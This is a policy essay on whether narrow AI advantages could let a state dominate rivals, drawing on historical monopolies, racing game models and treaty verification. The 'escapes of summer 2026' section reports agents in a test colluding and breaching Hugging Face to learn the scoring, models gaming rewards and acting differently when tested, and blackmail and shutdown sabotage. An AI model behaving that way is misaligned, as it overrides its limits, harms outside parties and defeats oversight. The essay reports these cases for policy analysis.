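In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin describes how badly Americans misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gave three different estimates in three months of 1945: seven to ten years, five to twenty, and fifteen to twenty. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 11 months after that estimate. Five years had been a popular estimate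 since 1945, and people kept repeating it as time passed, so the expected date kept moving later.

People with more secret information tended to make worse predictions about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. Groves knew that an organisation he controlled held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build a whole nuclear industry. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who gave more weight to the science, predicted in 1946 that another country would need about five years to build a bomb. According to Gordin, Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet programme down. But he failed to allow for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his own project. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it.

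The Soviet government encouraged the confusion. It hinted about the bomb in 1947 to discourage an American attack, then kept quiet about its real test so that it could build a stockpile first. An American president who wanted to use the monopoly before it ended would probably have thought he had several more years.

Gordin thinks this was easier to forecast than AGI, because the Americans had one rival to watch and already knew how to build the technology. A state with a secret lead in hacking or submarine detection would face a forecasting problem of intermediate difficulty. It would know what it had built, but several rivals might be close behind, and a data centre training a rival system could look much like any other.

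### What the monopoly gained

The Soviet Union was cautious before it had an atomic bomb. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and gave up when Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date in 1946, then left within about two months. That summer Moscow demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits, but dropped the demand when Turkey, with American and British support, said no.

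In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. The American atomic monopoly did not prevent this challenge, but *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that it helped keep the challenge small. Soviet forces made no preparations for a wider war. They did not jam the radars that guided the aircraft supplying the city, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. The Soviets also let food and coal reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

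The evidence that the bomb caused this restraint is indirect. Stalin certainly feared American nuclear weapons, and in 1950 he worried that a few could destroy Moscow. But there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb in their decisions about Berlin, and they had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The one American attempt at a nuclear threat during the crisis was feeble because the 60 bombers sent to Britain could not carry nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders probably knew it.

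The historian David Holloway thinks the American nuclear monopoly made the Soviet Union less willing to use force, because war might bring a nuclear attack, but also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like weakness. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* adopts his conclusion. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, took a hard line in negotiations in September 1945 to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

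The nuclear monopoly probably helped the United States keep what it already had. It did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, and it made Stalin want a bomb more urgently. If a state gained a narrow lead in AI, its rivals might likewise avoid open conflict while refusing concessions and hurrying to catch up.

### Calls for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its monopoly while it lasted. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) hoped for an international authority that would control all uranium and be the only body allowed to make atomic bombs. He considered this utopian. As a less desirable alternative, he suggested that the United States could form a close military alliance and force every country outside it to disarm. He thought this might take one or two wars, but expected them to be short. He doubted that the United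 States would do it, because he thought it had too much respect for international justice.

Over the next three years Russell repeatedly argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Scholars still disagree about whether he was advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for an attack from calling for a threat, and asks whether the person making the threat expects it to work. He finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported a threat that he thought would probably succeed without war. By March 1948 Russell offered no opinion on whether Moscow would give in. In a private letter that May, he wrote that he did not think Moscow would yield without a war, but he still supported the threat.

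*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* also concludes that Russell's aim was to prevent a war. Lackey maintains in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that Russell did call for preventive war, and says that Perkins draws many moral distinctions that Lackey's own analysis leaves out. These distinctions matter for judging Russell but would have mattered less to Moscow, which would have faced war if it refused. Russell acknowledged this in 1959, when he said that nobody can make a threat without being ready to carry it out.

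John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured attacking first, according to the management magazine Dialogue Review. Perkins, citing a 1987 book by Kaku and Axelrod, adds that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks. But military staffs prepare for many wars their governments do not intend to start, and the policy Truman approved in September 1948 only required the United States to be ready to use nuclear weapons if war came.

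### Why Washington held back

The military obstacles alone might have kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union, since even a successful bombing campaign could have left the Soviet army in Paris. But American leaders also had other reasons for restraint. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, explains that by 1949 Americans associated surprise atomic attacks with aggressors and considered them contrary to their own constitutional and military traditions. They also valued the bomb as a cheap way to keep order without conquering anyone. In 1946 the United States had proposed giving up its monopoly to an international agency, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

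Dialogue Review gives Bostrom's more general explanation of why human governments pass up such chances. People will rarely risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. A coalition strong enough to seize power may also split over how to use it. Seizing power can also have unacceptable consequences. Bombing 20 Soviet cities would have killed an enormous number of people, and the American public might not have supported it.

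Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI would be free of most of these restraints. A government using a narrow system would still face them, because people would make the decisions and worry about losing their own cities or their allies. But AI could weaken these restraints. The magazine describes a hypothetical state that could safely disarm every other country without killing anyone. Leaders who would never have bombed Moscow might be willing to do that, and their voters might let them.

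The kind of government also matters. Truman led a democracy whose public was tired after a long war. A dictator or small group that had secretly gained exclusive use of a powerful AI system would not need the agreement of a legislature or the public, so the American case offers little reassurance about how they would behave.

Any state that tried to turn a technological lead into control over a rival today would face a harder target. In 1948 the Soviet Union could invade Western Europe but had no significant means of attacking American territory, whereas Russia could now destroy American cities within an hour. The United States failed to control the Soviet Union even with a nuclear monopoly, so a lead in hacking or surveillance would have to achieve much more to control a rival with nuclear weapons.

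### Russell's forecast

Around 1950, Russell forecast that unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in extinction, barbarism or a single world government. None of these had happened by 2000. UnHerd, a British online magazine, suggests several reasons, including the decline of communism, the value of trade and the fear of mutual destruction. It also points out that a country needs a whole arsenal and the means to launch it to threaten mutual destruction, and that most countries have decided this isn't worth the trouble.

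In 2000 the United States was a long way from the world government that Russell described, though defenders of his forecast say it was closer to right than it looks. The country had no serious economic or ideological rival, and it largely set the rules of the international system. But Russia could still have destroyed the United States, China had nuclear weapons too, and American leaders could not have ordered either country to disarm.

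The other defence of Russell's forecast, that military technology unexpectedly stagnated, is weaker than it seems. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, after Russell had made his forecast, and hydrogen bombs were vastly more powerful than atomic bombs. He had also expected a nuclear war as soon as the Soviet Union had a large stock of atomic bombs, whether or not anyone invented something worse. The Soviet Union did build a very large stock, but no nuclear war followed.

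Some of Russell's defenders also think the danger was real and the world was lucky. They may be right, since we can't infer the odds of war from one peaceful half-century. But Russell claimed much more than a serious risk of war. He wrongly assumed that armed rivals could not live with each other for long, and people who now expect AI to produce a single ruler often assume the same.

### Allied codebreaking

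The Allies' success against German ciphers in the Second World War looks more like a narrow advantage in AI. Polish mathematicians broke the German army's Enigma cipher in the early 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park then used electromechanical machines called bombes to search through possible Enigma settings much faster than people could. They read many German messages for most of the war, while the German authorities still believed the cipher was safe.

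The British lead was less secure than this suggests. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages again until December. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading an important Allied convoy cipher. The British had better machines but did not realise how much the Germans knew.

The British also had to hide the fact that they could read enemy messages. If a decoded message revealed the route of an enemy supply convoy, they might send a reconnaissance aircraft over the convoy before attacking, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. Such precautions took time, and sometimes commanders could not act on what they knew.

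Codebreaking helped the Allies steer convoys away from submarines and prepare for battles. But the Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land, and Britain led the work on Enigma yet ended the war weaker relative to the United States and the Soviet Union than before.

This case supports the idea that a secret technical lead can last for years if the victim suspects nothing. It is a poorer guide to hacking, because the British mostly intercepted radio signals, which left no trace on the German machines, and they could keep using what they learned as long as their cover stories worked. A hacker has to enter the victim's computers and could lose much of that access in the first attack.

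### The Spanish conquests

Only the Spanish turned their lead into lasting rule over their rivals. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses the conquests to suggest how a small group might seize power with advanced AI. He cautions that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

The Spanish invaders had steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could make these quickly, so the technological lead lasted for decades. Yet the Spanish could easily have lost. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, but in 1520 he and his men had to fight their way out at night with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs.

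According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies by the final assault in May 1521. Smallpox had also killed many people on every side, but it did far more damage to the local population than to the Spanish, many of whom had survived the disease as children. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of them too.

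Kokotajlo reports that Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, and then found local groups willing to help him against the rest of the empire. Even so, a small Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

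The Spanish conquests are a good argument against the common claim that an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. The Spanish gained control of whole regions by using other people's armies. They were lucky that an epidemic struck when it did, but in most periods it is easy to find rivals who resent the strongest local power. A state with a narrow lead in AI might likewise offer weaker countries protection or technology in return for their help, and subdue them later.

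Modern states would be harder to surprise, though. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans and could not know what the Spanish had done in the Caribbean. Modern governments have studied each other for generations, and many would ask what the leader planned to do once it no longer needed them. No modern state could count on an accidental epidemic that mostly spared its own people, either. Most importantly, a nuclear power could strike back at an attacker's homeland, which the Aztecs could not do. Capturing its ruler might not prevent this, since some nuclear powers have arranged for their forces to retaliate even if the whole government is lost.

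### HMS Dreadnought

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906, little more than a year after starting work on it. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships had four heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It was so much better that people soon called all earlier battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

But Japan and the United States were already planning similar ships with more big guns, and Germany completed its first dreadnought in October 1909, so Britain's lead over its main rival in this type of ship lasted less than three years. The new design also reduced the value of Britain's older battleships, which had been the largest such fleet in the world. Germany had fewer old ships and so lost less, and it could now compete in a class where Britain had only a small head start.

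Britain stayed ahead of Germany by building more dreadnought battleships. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 20 and Germany had 13. This lead was enough to keep the German fleet mostly in port and to blockade German trade, but it did not prevent the war or decide it quickly.

Britain and Germany could count the ships in each other's yards, so Britain had a better idea of its lead than Truman had of his. Even so, in 1909 British politicians and newspapers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and a public campaign pressed the government to order eight ships at once. The fear turned out to be exaggerated.

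The case suggests that a breakthrough can hurt the country that makes it. A navy with the world's best crewed submarines might regret developing cheap underwater drones if its rivals could soon build thousands of their own. Like Britain, it would have a short lead in the new weapon and a large investment in the old one.

AI models are also much easier to copy than ships. Germany needed shipyards, heavy guns and trained crews, and it took until 1914 to finish widening the Kiel Canal so that its new battleships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. A thief who stole a model's weights would need only the computers to run them. Even without theft, the best freely available models lag by only four months, so a state that relied on having a better general model would keep its lead for roughly an eighth as long as Britain did with Dreadnought.

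## Why do the arguments against racing to AGI lose force here?

Opponents of a race to AGI usually argue that the winner would suffer too, so even a selfish government should hold back. The first country to build AGI might provoke a war, lose control of the system, or see its citizens lose their freedoms to the few people in charge of it. This argument is weaker against a race for a narrow advantage, such as a much better submarine detector. A navy has little reason to fear losing control of a detector, so more of the danger falls on other countries. The main papers are about AGI or superintelligence, so applying their arguments to narrower systems is an inference.

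### The case against an AGI race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that supporters of a race make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. They then describe three dangers that a state would have to survive one after another to win the race.

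The first danger is war. A nuclear power that expected a rival's project to destroy its deterrent might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid a serious risk of this in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no reason to race them.
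- It might hide its progress, which would be very hard with such a large project.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Spying would not solve the problem for either side. If rivals could steal the leader's work, its lead would shrink, and if they could not, they would have more reason to attack.

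The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make this more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The advantage would probably be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, since slower progress would let rivals catch up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

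The third danger is tyranny at home, because whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman address this point mainly to Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy from China.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five catastrophic risks. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize power. People might use an obedient one to dominate everyone else. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Rapid change might cause one disruption after another until society collapsed. Finally, people might gradually hand power to AI systems that each did what their users wanted. Many supporters of a race hope that technical research will solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as its designers or users intend. The paper points out that this would remove only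 the first risk.

Another argument against racing is that it makes safety research harder. If racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI is the newest for only half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it and use it in their work. Many safety methods also depend on being able to stop development. A test that shows a model is too dangerous to develop further is of little use to a government that will develop it anyway.

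In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of such a race: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control. They note that the first two are familiar from past arms races, but the third is new, and they think it could be far worse because it might end in human extinction.

The risk that a superintelligence escapes control matters so much to the case against racing to AGI because it threatens the winner even if its project is secret or its government is a dictatorship. By contrast, rivals have to notice a project before they can attack it, and a dictator may not mind tyranny.

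In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A government that cared only about national survival would build, even though this endangered all of humanity. With a narrow system, the risk of losing control might fall to 1 per cent, which would make the decision to build much easier.

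The fear of losing control also gives rivals a reason to help each other. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has an interest in sharing safety methods. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state would have less reason to help a rival fix a narrow system, such as a submarine detector, because it would usually benefit if that system failed.

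### What each audience already believes

People's reactions to a warning about narrow AI would depend on what they already expected from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that make its opponents' arsenals useless. Some hope that a coalition of democracies could get ahead and then offer China a deal instead of attacking it.

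Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree that AI will soon become this powerful. But they expect people to lose control of superintelligence, which would lead to human extinction or permanent subjection. They say an AI system might, for example, copy itself to other computers, manipulate the people in charge of it, or become so useful that nobody would be willing to switch it off.

According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do much of the work that people do now without overturning the international order, letting one state conquer the rest, or wiping out humanity. Its supporters disagree about nearly everything else, including whether most people will keep their jobs.

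Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. They would have much less to disagree about if the system were narrow. Those who believe in the dominance doctrine would learn that dominance might be achievable sooner and at less risk. Amadori and colleagues' examples of how advanced AI could bring military superiority include cyberattacks, missile defence and drone swarms, none of which obviously requires superintelligence.

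Someone who fears extinction would lose their main reason to oppose the project. They might even support it, because the winner could use its power to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. Turchin's plan for a worldwide AI police is based on this idea. Others who share this fear would object that a government with such power would be tempted to build superintelligence itself.

A believer in replacement might accept that AI could improve sonar or hacking but would probably doubt that this would let one country rule the others, and the evidence so far mostly supports that doubt. They would then see a race for better sonar as ordinary military competition, which countries have rarely thought worth giving up.

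Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge between the doctrines, and they discuss Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, under more than one. He has called for democracies to gain a lasting lead in AI, and has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. An official with similar views might accept part of the case against an AGI race and still want to be first with a narrow system.

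### A worked example

A simple game shows how the risk of losing control of an AI system changes the decision to race. Two states each decide whether to race to build a system that would give its owner control over the other. If neither races, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets 5 and the loser gets −5. If the system escapes control, both states get −10, whichever of them built it. Racing also lowers a state's payoff by 1.

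A state that races alone always wins unless the system escapes. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let *L* be the chance that the system escapes whenever anyone races. A state that races alone can then expect

5(1 − *L*) − 10*L* − 1 = 4 − 15*L*.

The table gives the expected results for a high and a low value of *L*. The numbers are invented. The low value represents a narrow system that its owner can nearly always control.

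| What the states do | *L* = 0.4 | *L* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | −2 for the racer, −7 for the other | 3.7 for the racer, −5.1 for the other |
| Both race | −5 each | −1.2 each |

When *L* is 0.4, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because a payoff of 0 is better than −2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because −5 is better than −7. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both states prefer mutual restraint, and neither has a reason to break it as long as it trusts the other to hold back.

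When *L* is 0.02, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gets it 3.7 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −1.2 instead of −5.1 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race although both would prefer a mutual halt. Each would race even if it trusted the other to hold back, so trust is no longer enough to prevent a race.

The change comes when *L* falls below about 27 per cent, because a state then gains by racing alone. Expert estimates of the danger lie on both sides of this figure. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI that range from zero, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95 per cent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the danger. The list gives 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, but he has elsewhere said 10 to 20 per cent over three decades.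 None of these is an estimate of *L*, and Amodei's includes misuse and conflict as well as loss of control. But they suggest that well-informed people could disagree about which game the states in an AGI race were playing, though they would probably disagree less about a submarine detector.

States also need less trust in each other when the risk of losing control is high. When *L* is 0.4, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, but when *L* is 0.6, a one-in-six chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that an agreement on superintelligence could work with far from perfect verification. With *L* at 0.02, a state would have an incentive to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so an agreement would also have to punish cheating or expose it early enough for the other side to respond.

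The states may not be equally strong. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both race. With *L* at 0.02, it can expect

0.98 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) − 0.2 − 1 = 2.72.

The leader therefore prefers a race to a mutual halt, even if inspectors could enforce the halt perfectly. Its rival can expect about −5.1 whether it races or gives up, so it has strong reason to want a halt, but the game gives it nothing to offer the leader in return. A high enough risk of losing control can restrain even a state that is almost certain to win. If *L* were 0.4, the same leader would expect −2.6 from a mutual race and would prefer the halt.

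A much smaller advantage could also lead a state to reject a halt. With *L* at 0.02, a state prefers a race if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 62 per cent. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. If each state thought it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, both would refuse to stop, although they could not both be right.

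### What the published payoffs leave out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by changing the payoffs of a similar game in three steps. At first, mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone gives 4, a mutual race gives 2 and being left behind gives 0. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, then that of racing alone to 3 because AGI might not bring a decisive advantage. A state that trusts its rival to hold back is now indifferent between racing and holding back. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 because deterrence and cooperation would limit the catastrophic risks. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters.

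The last change is the hardest to apply to narrow systems. Much of the expected benefit of cooperation comes from avoiding disasters that would hurt everyone, and narrow systems probably cause fewer of them.

Their doubts about decisive advantage, by contrast, are stronger for narrow systems. Suppose winning only sometimes leads to control and otherwise gains the winner nothing. With *L* at 0.02, racing alone is worthwhile only if the chance of gaining control is more than about one in four. A leader convinced by the evidence on submarines and nuclear command systems might well put the chance lower than that, and would then have no reason to race for world domination.

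But the game leaves out the system's other uses. A better submarine detector would help a navy in an ordinary war, and a hacking model could protect a government's own networks. These uses might justify racing even if the leader never gained control over anyone. Rivals would still see the same capability growing and might not believe that the leader's aims were limited.

### Advertising the prize

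Anyone who warns that an AI system could give its owner control of the world also tells governments that the system is worth having. When the system is superintelligent, the warning also gives them a reason not to build it, because it might destroy whoever does. A warning about a narrow system gives no such reason, so the more convincingly it describes a new way to disarm a rival, the more a government may want to try it first.

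Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of an AI race could have a similar effect. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think China may feel forced to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies linked to the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is already racing. Some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat for their own benefit.

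Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that calls to race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025 they argued that there did not seem to be a real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, anyone could download plenty of models, and researchers were still moving between leading countries. A state that started a race might convince its rivals that they had to join.

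Supporters of a race have already made their aims public. Amodei wrote in 2024 of democracies turning superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

Playing down the system's power would avoid advertising it but would also make the warning less persuasive. A minister has little reason to seek a treaty if told that AI probably can't find enough submarines to disarm a rival, but if told that it probably can, may ask how soon their own navy could have it. Technical details make the problem worse, because evidence that would convince a sceptic might also help an engineer build the system.

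A warning does more harm if it tells governments something new. The major navies have hunted each other's submarines for decades, and intelligence agencies know that hacking is useful, so a general statement that AI could help with both would hardly change their plans. Describing a specific new way to combine the two might change them, particularly if the government that heard it was already ahead.

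### War and tyranny without AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that similar considerations apply to any general or specific capability that would give a decisive advantage, so they would probably reject the conclusion that their case applies only to AGI. Three of their five risks (deliberate misuse, preventive war and a series of disruptions) do not depend on an AI system being general. Katzke and Futerman treat narrower systems differently, suggesting separate agreements for autonomous drones and automated hacking because they think a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable.

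War is the most serious of the remaining dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in several ways, such as by finding submarines or attacking command systems, and systems well short of AGI could do most of these things. They also warn that AI advisers could shorten the time leaders have to decide, which would give them less chance to call the other side.

A high enough risk of war would restore the trust dilemma, because a catastrophe counts the same in the calculation whether it comes from the AI or from a frightened rival. Suppose racing in the game has a 25 per cent chance of causing a war as bad as losing control, in addition to the 2 per cent chance of losing control. Racing while the rival holds back is then worth slightly less than zero, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. With a 20 per cent chance of war, even the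 leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race.

But a leader has more hope of avoiding war than of avoiding the loss of control of a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, since rivals could watch its data centres, energy use and researchers' movements. A project to improve how a navy analyses its existing recordings would be much easier to disguise. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that such restraint has limits, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

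Hiding its advantage could protect the leader from a preventive attack but make a different kind of war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, and the state whose systems were compromised could end up in a war it would never have risked if it had known.

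The danger of tyranny depends on what the system does and who controls it. A system built to read foreign governments' messages could also read those of judges, journalists and opposition leaders, while a submarine detector would be almost useless for a coup. In a democracy, legislators and voters would have good reason to worry about a secret surveillance project even if it made their country stronger abroad. A ruler who wanted more power at home would see the project's domestic uses as an extra benefit. Katzke and Futerman's argument about democracy therefore gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not dissuade the leaders who decide whether to start one.

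### The escapes of summer 2026

The low value of *L* in the game depends on the assumption that a state can control a system that falls short of AGI. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this is not always true. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them.

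METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the breach in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

Rendall and colleagues cite METR's and OpenAI's reports on the breach as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They explain that developers train many systems by rewarding success, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers may not discover this in advance, because the leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

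In 2025, Amadori and colleagues could report only laboratory examples of AI resisting its developers. Models had tried to blackmail an engineer or sabotage a shutdown mechanism, but they were not yet capable enough to succeed. The Hugging Face agents reached a real company. That breach still fell short of a full loss of control, because the agents were not trying to avoid being switched off and OpenAI was able to stop them once it knew what they were doing.

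An escape of this kind would probably harm its owner much less than losing control of a superintelligence. Suppose that racing for a narrow system also has a 30 per cent chance of an incident that lowers the racer's payoff by 2. With *L* at 0.02, the value of racing alone falls from 3.7 to 3.1, so the state still races. The incident would matter much more if it started a war. An agent that broke into a nuclear command network by mistake could look exactly like the start of an attack, and its owner might not find out about the break-in for a week.

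The risk also differs between narrow systems. A hacking agent that plans its own actions and can reach outside networks might break into another company, whereas software that only classifies sonar recordings can make mistakes but cannot do that. Sub-AGI systems have made their most impressive public progress in hacking, and those systems are broad models that can do many other things. A state that relied on them for its advantage would therefore take on part of the risk that a narrower tool would avoid.

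More ordinary failures could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy may be able to manipulate it. Leaders who relied on such a system in a crisis could make a terrible decision even if the system followed its instructions.

Politicians may find these dangers easier to believe in than superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss as science fiction. When Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at hacking, a British minister wrote to business leaders about the threat within about a week. A government might also take a working submarine detector more seriously than a forecast about AGI. But rivals would also take the detector more seriously, and some might conclude that they had to attack before its owner could use it.

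## Why would governments struggle to see this coming and write rules against it?

To stop a rival from gaining an advantage through narrow AI, a government would first have to find the project, and would then need a rule that covered it. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on detecting the very large number of specialised chips that an AGI project needs to run for months. A system that only finds submarines or recognises missile launchers may need far fewer chips.

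### Signs of a large project

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present a full draft treaty and explain how states could find one another's AI projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can see its substations and power lines and detect its heat, and they would see the digging if its owner buried the lines. Inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre. Chip sales also leave records, and the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, so a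 foreign intelligence service might notice if many of them went to work on something secret.

Smaller projects are harder to find. For each group of chips, the table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find, and how much training it could do in 90 days, calculated from their assumptions. The chips are Nvidia H100s, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025. Training is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

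| Number of H100 chips | How hard they are to find | Training possible in 90 days, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 8 × 10²³ |

A narrow system might need much less than any of these. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman skill, yet its training took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4's did, according to *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in under two hours. The system's developers would probably repeat the training many times, but they could still do it all in one room.

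*The LLM Mirage* (2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces already use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. These models help in battle but would not let Ukraine rule anyone. Nobody knows how much computing power a decisive system would need, and collecting its data might be a much bigger job than training it.

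### Secret work and hidden strength

A narrow project could also be hidden inside an existing military programme. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. They hope whistleblowers would provide some of the missing information, and their draft agreement would protect people who reported a breach of it or a serious risk of human extinction. A new submarine detector might be neither, in which case an engineer who revealed it would be leaking a military secret without that protection.

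Rivals who found the computers would still not know what they were for. A satellite image of a naval data centre can suggest how much computing it does, but not whether the navy is tracking submarines or running its payroll. Rivals would also need to know how well the system worked, which the navy itself might learn only through exercises at sea. Since a covert capability is much less useful once rivals know about it, the first clear sign might be an attack. Even then, the victim might not know who was responsible. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a government attacked by an unknown foreign system would have much less information.

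### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers often regulate AI by the amount of computing used to train it, because they can set a threshold before anyone builds the system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

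*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that limits on training compute work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the limit are harmless. Developers may eventually be able to spread training across many small clusters instead. A dangerous narrow system might be below the limit from the start.

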